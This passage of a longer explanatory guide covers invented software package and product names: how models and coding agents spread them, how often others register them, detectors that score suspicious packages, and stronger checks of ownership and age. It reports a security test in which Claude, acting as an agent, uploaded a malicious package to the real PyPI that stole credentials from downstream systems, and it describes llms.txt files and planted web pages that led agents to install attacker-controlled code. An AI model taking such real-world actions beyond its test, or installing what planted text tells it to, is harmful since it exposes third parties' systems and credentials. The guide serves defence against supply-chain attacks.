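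Eriksen, who works for Aikido Security, found the name while searching public code for packages that nobody had published. On January 14, 2026, he registered it with an empty package so that no attacker could. By then, 237 GitHub repositories contained the instruction.

That number makes the spread look broader than it was. All 237 repositories go back to the same project, and most are direct copies of it. One user had put the file into more than 30 of their own repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese. No major project had adopted it.

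The evidence that anyone used the instruction is even weaker. According to Eriksen, a new npm package typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from security scanners and servers that copy the registry, and then none. His package got about 74 on the first day and 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. He attributes these 12 later downloads to agents following the skill. That is plausible, but download counts don't show who downloaded a package or why. He reports that nobody was harmed.

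The react-codeshift case shows a risk in searching for a name as well as in installing the package. Before January 14, a search of public code would have found the exact name in hundreds of files, inside instructions that looked competent. Someone checking the list by counting matches would have confidently kept the entry, even though every match repeated one model's mistake.

### How often someone registers an invented name

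Churilov's five models produced their invented names in April 2026, and he checked the registries again in November. By then, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1 percent. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two others were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, so it is unknown how many of the registrants were attackers. Researchers and defenders register such names too, as Eriksen did.

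He could test whether publishing invented names attracts squatters because his list of the names that all five models shared was public by mistake from April 30 to November 7. In that time, somebody registered 1 of its 104 names, compared with 24 of the 2,178 names he had never published, or about 1 percent of each group. In the comparison he had planned beforehand, which used names of similar length and frequency, people had registered none of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished ones. These results make a large effect of publication unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

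Previously registered names may be a bigger problem than newly registered ones. The models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it. npm keeps a placeholder for 13 of these names, so the packages still appear to exist in a simple lookup.

If the 1.1 percent also applied to products, someone would register about nine of the 830 invented product names in the earlier example catalog within six months. No study has measured the true number, but it is probably lower, because a convincing product website takes more work than a package upload and coding agents install packages far more often than products such as radiology viewers.

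The clearest harm from an unclaimed name occurred during a security test of Claude, Anthropic's model. According to *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, by the security company Sophos, a document in the test environment included instructions for developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. Claude, running as an agent, uploaded a malicious package under that name to the real registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, according to *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an analysis by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. One was a security company's scanner, which installs packages to test them for malware. The code stole credentials from the scanner and used them to reach further into the company's network.

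Neither account shows that a model invented the name, so they are evidence about unclaimed names in general. They also support caution about download counts, because at least one of the 15 systems installed the package only to inspect it.

### Detectors that examine the package

A registry lookup accepts every squatted name, so two teams of researchers added a second test that looks at the package behind the name.

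*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a detector with two layers. The first checks whether the name exists on PyPI. If it does, the second scores the package on ten features. Eight concern the name, such as its length, its use of words like "magic" and its similarity to 15,000 popular package names. The other two, the number of listed maintainers and the presence of a link to GitHub, together carry 82 percent of the weight.

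Raj and Sahu wrote 300 requests for Python code, 105 of them meant to provoke invented package names. They sent every request to Llama 3.1 8B, then sent those it repeatedly failed to the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Across all the attempts, the detector judged 823 package names and flagged 179. Half of the flagged names did not exist on PyPI. The other 90 flags concerned registered names such as tabula and faiss, while the established projects are called tabula-py and faiss-cpu. Raj and Sahu conclude that about half of the inventions already existed as squats or poor lookalikes, which checking only whether a name exists on PyPI would have accepted.

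The evidence supports the second part of that conclusion but not all of the first. Raj and Sahu did not examine each package, and they acknowledge that some may be legitimate niche projects. Their list includes taskgraph, which they attribute to Mozilla, and haystack, the former name of haystack-ai.

Many of the flagged names may not be inventions. The name pil accounts for 36 of the 90 flags, but correct code for the image library Pillow contains the line "import PIL". Correct code for tabula-py also imports tabula. Together, pil, tabula, faiss, camelot and skimage account for 52 of the 90 flags. The detector reads import lines as well as installation commands, so it may have flagged correct code. Churilov had to remove the same error from his counts.

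Raj and Sahu had a list of 24 module names and their matching packages, but their detector consults it only if PyPI has no package under the module's name. This is sensible because the detector would otherwise approve a package that a squatter had registered as cv2, the module name of opencv-python. The detector's flags also reflect a real danger, since someone who reads "import tabula" and installs "tabula" gets whatever its owner has published, which may have nothing to do with tabula-py.

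In tests on package names from seven models, the second layer reached F1 scores of 0.83 to 1.00, but each test contained only 2 to 12 invented names. A single rule that flags a package only if it has neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link did about equally well. Both methods depend on information that real packages often lack. PyPI's public interface seldom includes a package's maintainers, and Raj and Sahu expect new legitimate packages to look suspicious for months. A squatter could also fill in the missing details, a case Raj and Sahu did not test.

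Hillah and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no flag with a probability. In their detector, a name missing from PyPI starts with a 98 percent chance of being a hallucination. A package registered within the previous 180 days gets 40 percent if it has had only one release, 30 percent if it lists no author, and 25 percent if its description is empty or a single word. If several of these apply, the detector uses the highest figure.

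The three lower figures are the researchers' own guesses, and the detector corrects them as people review its flags. The rule about missing authors starts as if reviewers had already examined ten such packages and found three bad ones. After s further bad packages and f false alarms, the probability is

(3 + s) / (10 + s + f)

Ten false alarms in a row would therefore lower the estimate from 30 to 15 percent. The initial guess carries only as much weight as ten observations, so real data will soon outweigh it if somebody does the reviewing.

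The researchers tested the detector on 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of these, 1,134 were written for ordinary programming tasks, and none contained an invented package once the researchers allowed for differing module names. The other 600 were written in response to requests for niche or made-up libraries, and 244 of them contained an invented package.

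| Rules in use | Pieces of code flagged | Correct flags | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing names only | 225 | 95.6% | 88.1% |
| Missing names and suspicious packages | 235 | 91.5% | 88.1% |

The rules about suspicious packages added ten flags but caught no more invented names, as judged by a PyPI lookup. The test counted any name registered on PyPI as real, so flagging a squatted name would have counted as an error. The test therefore can't measure how well the extra rules detect squatting.

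The ten flags concern two packages, pyzenith and chartcraft, which the requests had named. Both were recent and listed no author. Hillah and colleagues stress that both may be legitimate young projects, and neither appeared in a public database of malicious packages. They suggest sending a package to a person for review at a probability of 20 percent and blocking it only at 90 percent. Under that rule, both packages would be reviewed but not automatically blocked.

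### Web pages that point to the wrong thing

A maker's own website can direct readers to names that nobody owns, even though it seems like the best evidence a search can find. In August 2026, researchers at the firm Pandex reported on *llms.txt* files, which give AI agents a summary of a website's contents and often instructions for installing software. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, they looked at 6,214 websites of large companies, defence contractors and technology firms. On 120 of these, about 2 percent, a file pointed to a package or web address that nobody had registered.

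Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports 237 faulty references to packages. TechRadar also covers the finding, but the two outlets give different numbers of files, 8,265 in one and 8,565 in the other. Both list several causes, including renamed packages and typing errors, and TechRadar also lists text hallucinated by a model. Neither says how many references each cause explains, so the finding doesn't show how many of the names were invented.

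The researchers then registered some of the names and uploaded packages that only reported their own installation. A Fortune 500 company's system installed one in less than an hour, and a few dozen more installations followed. Agents built on Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes all installed such packages. Tom's Hardware also reports one case in which somebody had already exploited such a name with real malware.

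*We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) examined the traffic of 137,000 websites and found that 97 percent of llms.txt files received no visits in May 2026, so most of these files probably mislead nobody. Those of large software makers may get more visits. A check that searches for a product by name could also reach the same mistake through ordinary documentation pages.

Outsiders can deliberately plant false evidence. In the fake-brand experiment described earlier, all 12 models sometimes recommended a brand that existed only on pages the researchers had altered. An existence check could be even easier to fool, although the experiment did not test this. A fake brand has to compete with well-known ones to be recommended, but a single page presenting the product may be enough to pass an existence check.

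A search can return false support for an invented name even when nobody intends to deceive. If a catalog builder publishes a list that includes VoxelLume Viewer, the next builder's search may find that list, and the builder may count it as evidence that the product exists.

### What a stronger check asks

A stronger check is to find out who is responsible for a product and whether anyone else can confirm it. Each question below helps identify some squatted names, but also makes some real products look suspect.

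| Question | Evidence for a package | Evidence for a commercial product | Real products likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | An account that belongs to the project's known developers | A named company that other records confirm | Programs by one person or an anonymous group |
| How old is it? | A first release earlier than the list | Dated manuals, reviews or archived pages earlier than the list | New products |
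| Does the maker point to it? | Installation instructions on the project's own website | A product page on the maker's main website | Products whose maker has closed or changed hands |
| Who else describes it? | Separate projects that use it | Reviews by people who have run it | Niche products and those with little text in English |

A package's age is the clearest test if the builder records when the model wrote the list. A package that first appeared after that date can't be the one the model meant, however respectable its page looks. Churilov used this rule to separate names that already existed from names that somebody registered later. The rule rejects few real entries, because a model can seldom list a product before its release. It misses squatted packages that were registered before the list was written, so the builder should also look up each package in a database of known malware.

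For commercial software, an archived copy of a web page from before the list is better evidence than the date on the page, since the site's owner can put any date there. A maker may also have announced a product long before releasing it, so a release date later than the list is not enough to show that the name was invented.

Whoever registers a package also writes its description, and can name a famous company as its author or link to that company's website. A link from the company's own website to the package is much harder to fake, so the builder should find that website through a separate search rather than through the links on the package's page. The Pandex study shows that even a genuine maker's link can lead to an abandoned name that a stranger has since taken, so the builder should also check who owns the package now.

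Descriptions count as separate sources only if they were written independently. The 237 repositories that mentioned react-codeshift count as one source. If several pages share wording or an unusual error, the builder should look for the earliest page and count the rest as copies.

Requiring a confirmed owner and a dated history could remove many real products from a catalog. Suppose 5 percent of the 15,770 real products in the example catalog lack at least one of these. Deleting every entry that failed would remove about 790 real products to get rid of perhaps nine squats. The 5 percent is an assumption, but even at a much smaller share, the lost real products would outnumber the squats.

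As with other doubtful entries, it is usually better to keep these and mark their origin as unconfirmed. If someone has to try one, the safest place is a computer that holds no passwords and is isolated from the rest of the network.
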